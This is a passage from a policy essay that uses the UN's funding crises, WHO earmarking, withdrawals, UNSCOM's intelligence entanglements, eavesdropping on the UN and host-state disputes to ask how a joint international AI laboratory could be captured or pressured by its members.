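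In January Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. A UN official said the UN might have to close its New York headquarters by August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders. On 30 June the Assembly changed the rule on credits so that, for a four-year trial period, the UN will return only money it has actually received, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) explains. China's delegate had objected in February that such a change would not address the main cause, the largest contributor's arrears, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (2026).

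The United States paid about $160 million in February. In September it paid another $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman then said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) puts the American arrears still outstanding on 30 September at $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping.

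These three payments total $987 million. A year earlier, casquebleu had estimated that the United States might need to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote, and considered payment highly unlikely. Similarly, in December 1999 Washington paid $100 million to avoid suspension, CBS News reported. Article 19 therefore seems to constrain even the largest payer somewhat, but mainly by setting a minimum payment.

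Late payment can also hurt an organization, even if the member eventually pays in full. China, whose share of the UN regular budget is 20 per cent, paid $641.4 million on 1 September, although dues are payable early in the year. The UN official Massoud quotes considers this much less dangerous than not paying, since operations usually resume when the money arrives. An eight-month delay might be harder for a laboratory to absorb in the middle of a training run.

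### What withholding has bought

Schaefer credits American pressure with a $270 million cut in the regular budget, the largest in the UN's history, the loss of more than 2,900 posts, and a 15 per cent cut in peacekeeping budgets. The United States then released $160 million for the regular budget and $684 million for peacekeeping, after several missions were renewed and the UN committed to support a force against gangs in Haiti. Schaefer thinks such rewards are essential because members will not make concessions to a state that never pays.

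It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession by the UN. An organization that has run out of cash and cannot borrow has to cut posts whether or not it agrees with its debtor. Other large contributors may also have wanted a smaller budget.

An earlier episode is clearer because the United States set its terms in advance. In 1999 Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden wrote a law that promised the UN $926 million in back dues if it streamlined its bureaucracy and lowered the American share of its costs. In December 2000 the General Assembly cut the maximum share of the regular budget that any member could be charged from 25 to 22 per cent. It also agreed to cut the American share of peacekeeping in steps from 31 to 26.5 per cent, according to CBS News. The media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the first year's shortfall in the regular budget. The other members kept one threat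 of their own, since the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2001) records that they would review the ceiling at the end of 2003 and might adjust it if arrears remained a problem.

The United States had thus used its arrears as leverage to lower its future dues. Congress also passed a law in 1994 that caps American payments for peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the budget, while the UN charges a little over 26 per cent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, that difference adds about $60 million a year to the arrears, even if the United States pays everything the law allows.

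Such pressure is not always capture, since a smaller budget may benefit every member and a state can reasonably refuse to pay for waste. But Schaefer also recommends tying the payment of arrears to appointing more American citizens to key positions, which would use a debt owed to all members to gain an advantage for one. In 2002 the United States also threatened to withhold dues from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) while seeking the removal of its head, José Bustani.

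Arrears can also give a member control over individual programmes. The UN sends a separate bill for almost every peacekeeping mission, so a state can pay for the missions it likes and leave the others underfunded. In 2025 the United States indicated that it would pay for missions in Congo and Lebanon and for the UN support office in Haiti. Casquebleu calls this an à la carte approach. A joint laboratory that billed its members separately for safety research, computing power and each new model would let them choose what to fund in the same way.

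### Donors' priorities at the WHO

A government can withhold voluntary contributions without breaking any obligation, and it can earmark them, meaning restrict them to a purpose it chooses. In 2024 the United States gave UN organizations $3.2 billion in dues and $11 billion in voluntary contributions, by Schaefer's count. China gave $2.2 billion in dues and $265 million in voluntary contributions. At the end of 2025 the Trump administration pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief while leaving its dues unpaid.

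The WHO depends heavily on earmarked money. Its budget for 2022–23 was about $6.7 billion, of which members' dues covered roughly $960 million, or 14 per cent. Most of the rest was voluntary, and donors restricted most of that to particular programmes. In dues and voluntary money combined, the United States gave about $1.28 billion over those two years, Germany about $860 million and the Gates Foundation about $830 million. The foundation gave more than almost every member state, though it has no vote in the World Health Assembly, where member states approve the budget.

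In *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (2008), David Stuckler and colleagues compared the WHO's spending plans with the diseases that people suffer and die from. In 2006–07 the organization allocated 87 per cent of its budget to infectious diseases and 12 per cent to non-communicable ones such as cancer and heart disease, although these cause more deaths worldwide. The mismatch was greater for voluntary contributions than for members' dues. Since the WHO spends both kinds of money, this difference suggests that donors had shifted its priorities.

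This comparison has limits. Deaths are an imperfect guide to what the WHO should fund, because fighting an epidemic may need more international coordination than treating heart disease. WHO managers may also have used dues to fill gaps that donors left, which would have widened the difference between the two kinds of spending.

Polio illustrates the difficulty. In the 2010s polio eradication took up about a fifth of the WHO's budget, and the Gates Foundation has been one of its main funders. But member states had adopted eradication as a goal in 1988, before the foundation existed. The foundation made one of the WHO's many official aims much better funded than the others, rather than imposing a private aim. This falls short of capture, but it moves a decision about priorities from the governing body to the donor.

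Earmarking could have a similar effect in a joint AI laboratory. If one member paid generously for work on cyber defence and nobody paid for tests of whether the models deceive their operators, the laboratory would hire for cyber defence and neglect the tests, even though the board had never voted for those priorities. Cyber defence and cyber attack also need many of the same skills, so the donor might get useful military knowledge from a programme labelled as defensive.

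In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages to half of the organization's 2022–23 base budget, which excludes items such as emergency appeals. They aim to reach this level by 2030–31 at the latest, and approved increases of 20 per cent in 2023 and again in 2025. Because dues are harder to earmark, the increases should give the WHO more say over its own programmes. They also make it more dependent on the states with the largest dues. The United States had the largest share, at 22 per cent.

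### Leaving

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945, or roughly three a year in total. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other important members had left. Nationalism at home was not the main driver. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they argue that states often use exit to bargain for changes in the organization, and that leaving damages their reputation.

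Counting departures leaves out successful withdrawal threats, because a state that gets what it wants has no reason to leave. In most of the cases below, therefore, the threat had already failed.

The United States gave notice in 1975 that it would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO), and left in 1977. It had complained that the ILO applied its human rights standards selectively, ignored due process and took up political disputes unrelated to labour. The ILO had also given the Palestine Liberation Organization observer status, and did not withdraw it. The United States had paid a quarter of the ILO's budget, so the ILO had to cut staff and programmes when it left. Over the next two years, the ILO investigated abuses in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and took steps to protect the independence of workers' and employers' delegates. President Carter cited these changes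 when the United States returned in 1980.

The ILO case is probably the best example of exit as a bargaining tool. Washington had listed its grievances, the ILO could address several of them without giving up its purpose, and the notice period left time to negotiate. Some of the changes also made the organization fairer, so the ILO's concessions were not necessarily capture.

The evidence from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organization, is more mixed. The United States left at the end of 1984, objecting to UNESCO's management, budget and support for a "new world information order" that Western governments considered a threat to the free press. Britain left a year later. UNESCO got a new director-general in 1987 and backed away from the media proposals soon afterwards, but the United States did not return until 2003.

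In 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to any UN organization that does this, so the United States stopped paying at once. UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its dues and made deep cuts, but Palestine remained a member. The United States lost its vote in 2013, left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced another departure in July 2025. By then it provided only about 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget, and UNESCO said it planned no layoffs. Years of unreliable American payments had evidently led UNESCO to find other funding, which made the new withdrawal less of a threat.

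The American laws also illustrate a problem with automatic threats. The threat was credible because no president could easily waive it, but that also left nothing to negotiate after the vote on Palestine. It may still have discouraged other UN agencies from admitting Palestine, though that effect would not appear in budget records.

The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered it. The order cited the organization's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of other members and the size of American dues. The United States left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, halved its senior leadership team and planned to cut nearly a quarter of its staff. The other members still adopted a new pandemic agreement, their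 main project at the time, in May 2025, and approved higher dues for themselves the same month.

The United States badly damaged the WHO's finances but seems to have got few of the changes it wanted. Part of the reason may be that it offered no clear terms for staying, and an organization has little reason to make concessions if it doesn't know which ones would be enough. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave or stop funding 66 international organizations. Schaefer, who supports many of these decisions, complains that the administration left most of them unexplained.

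Both sides can carry on after departures like these. The United States can still run its own health programmes and deal with other countries directly. Few members of a joint AI monopoly could leave and carry on in this way. But a member that already had a copy of the model weights could leave and take much of the laboratory's value with it.

### Ceilings, reserves and independent income

A ceiling on contributions limits how much any one member can withhold. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has one in its founding convention, and Germany, its largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the members' contributions. Under a rule like Article 19 of the UN Charter, a 10 per cent ceiling would let the largest payer withhold at most 20 per cent of a year's budget before losing its vote. Shortening the grace period from two years to one would reduce that to 10 per cent.

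But a 10 per cent ceiling requires at least ten members willing to pay the maximum. A joint laboratory with two or three rich members could not manage that unless it kept its budget small. The UN's experience also suggests that ceilings can serve the dominant member, since the United States demanded the reduction to 22 per cent to save money. The UN ceiling covers only dues, so it does not limit contributions to the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency, which are almost entirely voluntary. The United States provided more than half of all government contributions to them in 2024. A ceiling for a laboratory would have to count every kind of contribution.

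Reserves give an organization time when a member withholds payment. To outlast a member that pays 22 per cent of the budget and withholds everything until it reaches the limit on arrears, the UN would need about 44 per cent of a year's budget in hand. Its Working Capital Fund holds about $250 million, or 7 per cent of the regular budget. In October 2025 the UN's chief of management told its budget committee that the organization had already borrowed all of the fund and was preparing to draw on its other cash. Even a full reserve would only postpone the problem if a member permanently refused to pay. Members may also dislike handing over large sums in advance, because a director with two years' money in reserve could ignore them for that long.

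The World Intellectual Property Organization earns more than 90 per cent of its income from fees, mostly for handling international patent applications, so a member that withheld its dues would hardly affect the budget. A joint AI laboratory would be the only lawful seller of advanced AI and could perhaps fund itself entirely from sales, without relying on any government's payments.

That would remove one of the few ordinary ways the members could restrain the laboratory's leaders. Refusing next year's budget restrains a director only if the director needs the board's money. As a compromise, all income could go into an account from which the board releases money each year, so that a majority could stop the money but no single member could. Independence would also depend on who the customers were. If half the income came from American companies and government departments, Washington could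 still press the laboratory by telling them to stop buying.

### Chips and electricity

Members can also contribute in kind, by supplying equipment or services. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France, gets about 90 per cent of its contributions this way. Governments like this arrangement because the work goes to their own industries. But one partner's late component may delay the whole project, however much money the others have.

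An AI laboratory would need enormous numbers of chips. American companies design most of the best ones, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company supplies the essential chipmaking machines. If a member failed to pay, others could cover the gap, as Turner did for the UN. But they could not replace missing chips if nobody else could make them, and under proposals like MAGIC, the export controls that protect the monopoly would also prevent an outside supplier from emerging.

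Chips that have already arrived are harder to withhold, which is a reason to transfer ownership on delivery and keep a stock of spares. The supplier could still refuse repairs, software updates or the next generation of chips. A supplier can cut off electricity in seconds, and a laboratory can store only a little. On-site generators and a connection to a second country's grid would help but would be expensive.

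A penalty based on monetary value would suit these contributions badly. Suppose a member's chips are valued at 10 per cent of the laboratory's annual budget. Under a two-year rule like Article 19, the member could deliver none for almost two years and keep its vote, even though the laboratory might be unable to train a new model in that time. The penalty for late supplies would have to depend on how much work the delay holds up and begin within weeks.

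## Leaks and inquiries: spying through inspectors and on UN headquarters

Evidence that a member secretly used an organization's access to people and places comes mostly from leaked documents and from insiders who talked. Budget records show who withheld money, but not this kind of secret use. The best-documented case is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for forbidden weapons in the 1990s.

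### Inspectors without an intelligence service

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and UNSCOM had to check that it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. Until both bodies finished, no country could buy Iraqi oil.

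Iraq hid much of what it had. At one military base in 1991, inspectors on a water tower saw trucks leaving by the back gate, chased them, and photographed giant magnets used to enrich uranium. David Kay, who led that team, says in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubts he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

UNSCOM had no intelligence of its own. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Duelfer and Sutterlin, 2000), UNSCOM's American deputy head recalls that the first staff didn't have maps. The United States supplied maps, briefings and a U-2 spy plane with its crews. The plane and crews cost about $7 million a year, and UNSCOM never paid for them. Washington kept control of the pictures. UNSCOM staff could sometimes look at satellite images but not take them away, and they could not carry U-2 photographs into Iraq. On the way to Iraq,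 inspectors could stop in Bahrain at an office called Gateway, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia offered secure rooms and briefings. Some talked to Gateway's staff again on the way home.

Governments also supplied most of the inspectors on secondment and kept paying them. Duelfer was on loan from the State Department, and an American had held his post from the start. In 1997 Russia proposed having five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but the proposal failed. Experts on ballistic missiles mostly work for armies, defence ministries and intelligence agencies, so UNSCOM had to recruit there. Its inspectors promised in writing not to take instructions from governments or pass on information without permission. But both Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM from 1997, assumed that many inspectors told their governments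 what they had seen.

### Two eavesdropping operations

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM learned how much it had missed, and its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, authorized an investigation into how Iraq concealed its weapons programmes. Inspectors arrived unannounced at sensitive sites while a U-2 photographed vehicles leaving and other inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, led many of these inspections.

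The inspectors carried radio scanners in backpacks, and some of the scanners came from Israel, according to Time. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings, so couriers took them to Britain, Israel and the United States, as Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. This left UNSCOM dependent on what those governments chose to give back. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January and had seen none of the data. By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues thought the scanners too dangerous for inspectors to carry, and the United States took over with automatic equipment. Ritter says that after this UNSCOM no longer knew what the Americans were collecting, or when.

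UNSCOM's leaders apparently knew nothing of a second operation. Their video monitoring system covered more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors had to drive out to fetch the tapes until March 1996, when the cameras began sending pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations that American technicians had built. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that these technicians were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the relays, some of which were near junctions of the Iraqi army's microwave network. Microwave beams are narrow and run from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble picking them up. The antennas recorded ordinary military communications, which helped American war planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons.

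American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but judged discovery unlikely. They wanted a second source to avoid relying on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Even close allies did not know. When an Iranian agent noticed encrypted transmissions from the UN's headquarters in Baghdad, Britain intercepted his report to Tehran and asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, for an explanation. Gellman's sources said the NSA did not provide one.

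If Gellman's account is right, the relay operation was plainly capture, because one member secretly used the organization's equipment for a purpose unrelated to its task. The joint operation is harder to judge because the units that guarded Saddam Hussein also moved the weapons, so a recording that helped an inspector find a missile could also help someone plan a coup. Once the tapes were in Washington, no rule about their purpose could have separated the two uses.

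### Ritter, Butler and Duelfer

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first detailed accounts on 6 January 1999, three weeks after UNSCOM had left Iraq just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. In the Post, Gellman (1999) relied on advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, who said that Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American eavesdropping. Some of them acknowledged that Annan was trying to push Butler into resigning. Annan's spokesman rejected this description of Annan's views the same day, in *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). Butler denied that his inspectors were spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

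*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials first described the intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspections. Later that month, American officials confirmed the joint operation. In late February, a State Department spokesman still dismissed the spying charges as Iraqi propaganda. A week later, Gellman reported the hidden antennas, and the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their earlier denials.

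Ritter, Butler and Duelfer all accept that UNSCOM knowingly used people from intelligence agencies and had little hope of getting past Iraq's concealment without them. They disagree about who was in control. Ritter thinks the United States ended up running the whole operation. In the Frontline interview *Richard Butler*, Butler replies that he approved some offers of help and refused others, but could not know whether somebody was "piggy-backing" on UNSCOM without telling him. Duelfer defends the interception as another way of gathering data, no different in principle from aerial photography.

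They also leave open what Duelfer knew. Gellman's sources said that the CIA had told Duelfer about the antennas so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere, but had not told Ekeus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Ritter says that when he took suspicions about American activity to Duelfer, Duelfer advised him to stop looking into it and warned of trouble with the FBI. These two accounts may not be independent, since Ritter was talking to reporters by then. In an interview, Duelfer says that governments did not plant people in UNSCOM, apart from one or two political cases late on, because UNSCOM asked for the people it needed. But governments could still have answered those requests with spies who had the skills UNSCOM wanted.

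Ritter's weakest claim is that the December 1998 bombing used information from his inspections. He says bombs hit barracks in Tikrit that only his team had seen. Butler strongly doubted the claim because the Pentagon had many other sources, but neither man could check.

Critics also attacked Ritter's reliability. In 1998 he warned senators that Iraq could rebuild its weapons within six months, but by 2002 he was calling the country largely disarmed. Salon (2002) quotes Butler as saying that Ritter had misled either him or the public. Ritter's later claim was much closer to the truth. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search that Duelfer came to head found no stockpiles.

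The joint operation is therefore well established. The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from several anonymous officials and from documents that Gellman describes, so their existence is probable but officially unconfirmed. Ekeus at first could not believe they existed, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed them. Weeks later he told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment".

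It is unclear how much the spying helped destroy UNSCOM. Kay blames Iraq's obstruction and thinks Ritter's revelations did the final damage. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that reports of the spying may have fatally undermined the commission's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq when the reports appeared, but the reports made it harder for the Security Council to send the same organization back.

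### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Ekeus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war that the British government had forced this through despite American doubts, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. The Council wanted inspectors who counted as international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. The UN employed them and paid them from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but expect none in return.

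These rules removed a conflict of interest. An UNSCOM inspector's salary and promotion had often depended on a defence ministry that wanted to know what he had seen. The new source of money mattered less than it might seem, because UNSCOM had also drawn on Iraqi oil revenue in its last years and had used it to pay Germany for helicopters.

Duelfer thinks direct employment can even make discipline harder. UNSCOM's chairman could remove a seconded inspector by calling his government, whereas a UN employee could appeal. Hussein Kamel told Ekeus that Iraq had been paying one of UNSCOM's translators, but a defector's word was unlikely to satisfy an appeals board. UNSCOM could only move suspected employees away from sensitive material.

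UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion in March 2003. It still needed governments to suggest sites, and U-2 planes also flew for it. Its chairman, Hans Blix, later said that inspectors had found anything of interest at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. The tips were probably just poor, but a government could also steer inspectors by choosing which tips to pass on. It could do this without placing a spy among them, and the ban on sending intelligence back to governments would not prevent it.

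UNMOVIC seems to have kept its judgement independent. Blix reported that Iraq had left questions unanswered. He did not endorse American and British claims that it had stockpiles, but the two governments went to war anyway.

### Eavesdropping on the UN

A member can also spy on the organization itself to learn what its staff and the other members are planning. The UN considers this a breach of the treaties that protect its offices.

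On 2 March 2003 the Observer, a British newspaper, published a memo leaked by Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's eavesdropping agency GCHQ. In the memo, an NSA official asked for help with a "surge" of surveillance against Security Council delegations, particularly those of Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria and Guinea. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to authorize war with Iraq and were short of votes. British prosecutors charged Gun with breaking the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004. The day after they dropped it, Clare Short, who had resigned from the British cabinet over Iraq, said that she had read transcripts of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's conversations.

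The memo Gun leaked is strong evidence that the NSA made the request, but it does not show what, if anything, the two agencies collected or whether the information changed anyone's mind. Their governments dropped the resolution for lack of support, so any information the agencies did collect did not win them the vote.

In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. Unnamed American officials told the paper that the Bush administration was searching the calls for material to use against him. ElBaradei had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, and Washington opposed giving him a third term, which he nevertheless won in 2005. If the report is accurate, any head of a joint laboratory would have to assume that an unhappy member might be recording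 her calls, and she might become more cautious even if nobody threatened her.

In 2010 WikiLeaks published leaked American diplomatic cables. One, sent in 2009 in the name of Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, asked diplomats to collect details of UN officials, including passwords, credit-card numbers and biometric data. The State Department responded to the leak by saying that its diplomats were not spies. Like Gun's memo, the cable proves that a request was made but doesn't show what resulted.

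Drawing on documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA, Der Spiegel reported in 2013 that the agency had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in the summer of 2012. Within about three weeks, the number of UN communications it could decode rose from 12 to 458. The NSA had also caught Chinese intelligence trying to eavesdrop on the UN.

The United States appears in nearly all these cases. It may well spy on the UN more than anyone else, but it has also had more leaks. Gun, Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked the cables, all had access to American secrets, and newspapers could print what they released. A Russian or Chinese official who did the same would run a much greater risk. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such spying happens or which members do it most. Gellman's sources said that the United States had abandoned the antennas in Iraq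 before the public heard of them.

### The Amano cable and Iran's accusations

Another of the published cables concerns ElBaradei's successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano. The IAEA's board narrowly elected him in July 2009, with American support. That October the US mission in Vienna reported to Washington that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme. He had also said he would need to make some concessions to developing countries.

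The cable is good evidence that Amano offered Washington his support, but much weaker evidence that Washington controlled the agency. It is a diplomat's account of a private conversation, and both men had reason to make the relationship sound close. Amano's record in office is also mixed. In 2011 the IAEA published a detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work, based partly on intelligence from member states, something ElBaradei had been unwilling to do. But after the nuclear agreement of 2015, Amano repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, even while President Trump was denouncing the agreement and after he withdrew the United States from it.

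Iran has made more serious accusations against the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in the war, according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. Iran has restricted inspections since the attacks, and inspectors cannot account for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026).

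On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, the first such referral in twenty years. Two days later Iran's foreign ministry said that Grossi had turned technical reporting into a justification for war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, has also accused Grossi of giving Iran's enemies sensitive information.

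The votes and their dates are public record. It is plausible that governments used the agency's reports to argue for military action, but this would not show that the reports were biased, because an accurate report can also help an attacker. Leaking inspection secrets, as Eslami alleges, would itself be serious misconduct, but he has offered no public evidence for it.

In June 2025 an Iranian outlet published documents, supposedly stolen from Israel, as evidence that Grossi had cooperated with Israel. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, which reprints an article from an Israeli newspaper, describes one as an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body that coordinates export controls. Another is an email exchange with someone whom the Iranian outlet identified, without proof, as an IAEA representative.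 Even if both are genuine, they show only ordinary diplomatic contact.

Eslami's accusations lack the kind of evidence that made Iraq's charges against UNSCOM credible. American officials confirmed part of Iraq's charges, and UNSCOM's own staff described the rest. Iran's interest in making its accusations does not make them false. Iraq had an interest too, and American officials dismissed its charges shortly before much of their substance came out. But Grossi said during the war that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which someone taking orders from Iran's enemies would be unlikely to volunteer.

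### Finding secret AI projects

A joint AI monopoly would need inspectors to look for forbidden AI projects. They could find some signs themselves, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and need visible cooling equipment, and anyone can now buy satellite pictures. An American think tank used such pictures in 2026 to follow construction at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain tunnels, which IAEA inspectors could not enter. But a project hidden inside an existing military site might be discovered only through an intercepted call or an informant, and governments control most of that intelligence.

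The states with the best intelligence services would also be among those most able to run a secret project. They would report a rival's hidden data centre but not their own. UNSCOM met a milder form of this problem. Duelfer says some Security Council members refused to say what they had sold to Iraq, while complaining that the inspections were too slow.

The laboratory would hold model weights, training methods and knowledge of weaknesses in systems that other governments used. These would be worth far more to members than information about Iraqi troop movements. A member that lent the laboratory a network engineer or gave it security cameras would have the same opportunity to spy as the technicians who built the relay stations in Iraq.

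The simplest protection is to separate the search for secret data centres from the work of the laboratory. The searchers don't need to enter the laboratory, so a government can help them without getting access to the models. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would suit such an inspectorate. The laboratory could buy its own equipment and let engineers from rival states take it apart before installation. This would help, but Ekeus relied on much the same safeguard, and the Iraqis evidently missed the antennas.

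An inspectorate can also become less dependent on governments as it learns. Duelfer says that by 1995 UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government. It could test an informant by asking him to describe the factory where he claimed to have worked. AI inspectors who kept good records of chips, buildings and engineers might gain a similar advantage after some years, though they would be weakest at the start.

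Secrecy would remain a problem. UNSCOM told very few people about its surprise inspections, because Iraq often seemed to know where the inspectors were going. Duelfer thinks the secrecy made France and Russia uneasy about what the inspectors were really doing. In a joint AI monopoly, the state under suspicion might sit on the board. If the chief inspector told the whole board about a visit in advance, that state would have time to move the chips. If she told only the states that had supplied the intelligence, the others would have to trust that those states were not using the visit for their own purposes.

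She could keep each plan secret until the inspection was over and then show the board the full record, including who had supplied the information, equipment and staff. The board could then look for misuse, but only in what she knew and had recorded. Ekeus and Butler could have given the Security Council every paper they had without revealing the antennas. The antennas took three years to become public. In that time, a member with a similar device in the laboratory could have copied several generations of models.

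## Legal disputes over headquarters and infrastructure: what a host state can do

Every international organization must keep its offices and computers on some state's territory. That state may spy on them, but it can also obstruct the organization openly, with border guards, courts and regulators. Open obstruction leaves better evidence than spying, because both sides usually publish their legal arguments.

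### Headquarters agreements

Most organizations have two layers of legal protection. The founding treaty grants privileges, such as freedom from tax, and immunities, which protect the organization from lawsuits and searches. A separate headquarters agreement with the host state settles the details. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, describes both layers in its plans for an advisory centre on investment disputes. A template from ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, for such an agreement with Spain covers the inviolability of the premises, immunity from Spanish courts, and the right of delegates and staff to enter and live in the country. The UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) gives the usual reason for these protections, which is that an organization needs them to function independently.

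These rules grew out of diplomacy, where reciprocity helps enforce them. A government that raids an embassy has to worry about its own embassies. But the Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series* points out that states had to modify that principle for delegates accredited to an organization. An organization has no territory on which to retaliate. It can complain, go to arbitration or move, and its members can put pressure on the host.

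Sometimes the host's own courts enforce the agreement. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law that required the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to close its observer mission at the UN in New York. The UN asked for arbitration under the 1947 headquarters agreement, and the United States refused to take part. The International Court of Justice advised in April 1988 that the United States had to arbitrate, but the court could not compel it to do so. In June an American judge ruled that Congress had not clearly overridden the agreement, and the mission stayed open. The Reagan administration did not appeal. If Congress had written the law more clearly, the judge would probably have had to apply it, because in American law a later statute can override a treaty.

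### Entry to the UN in New York

The 1947 agreement bars American authorities from obstructing travel by delegates and others the UN invites on official business, regardless of relations between their governments and the United States. When Congress approved the agreement, it added that the agreement would not weaken the right of the United States to safeguard its own security. American governments have read this as permission to refuse some visas, but the UN's lawyers have never accepted that reading.

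In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, wanted to address the UN General Assembly, but the State Department refused him a visa, saying that he condoned terrorism. The Assembly deplored the decision by 151 votes to 2, with only Israel voting with the United States. It then moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, at some expense and inconvenience to the UN, and Arafat addressed it there on 13 December.

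In August 2025, shortly before the Assembly's yearly meeting of world leaders, the State Department denied or revoked the visas of Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, and about 80 other officials. It exempted the Palestinian mission in New York. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video. France, Britain and several other states recognized Palestine that same week, so the refusals probably achieved little diplomatically, but Abbas did miss the private meetings that leaders hold around the speeches.

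The United States probably broke the agreement both times, and faced few consequences. But both disputes concerned speeches, which delegates can give from anywhere, whereas engineers examining a joint laboratory's chips would need to be in the building. A host that delayed one member's visas for a few months could leave that member dependent on other people's reports without formally refusing anyone.

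### SWIFT

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to tell each other to make payments. In 2001 nearly all cross-border payments relied on it. SWIFT kept identical copies of each message for 124 days at data centres in the Netherlands and Virginia, so that it could carry on if one centre failed. As a result, a payment from Madrid to Vienna left a record in the United States.

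After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information) on SWIFT's American office. SWIFT could not easily pick out individual messages, so it handed over large batches. Under limits that SWIFT negotiated, Treasury analysts could search the data only in connection with terrorism, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's staff could block a search. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT knew of the arrangement, but the public learned of it only in June 2006, from the New York Times and other newspapers. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying with the subpoenas. US and Belgian legal demands conflicted, and the United States could punish SWIFT sooner than Belgium could.

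In 2007 SWIFT decided to build a centre in Switzerland and keep messages between European countries out of the United States. The change took effect around the end of 2009, more than eight years after the US Treasury's first subpoena. The Treasury then needed European consent to get those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a second in July, under which the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request. The Treasury continued to receive data under terms that Europeans had helped to write.

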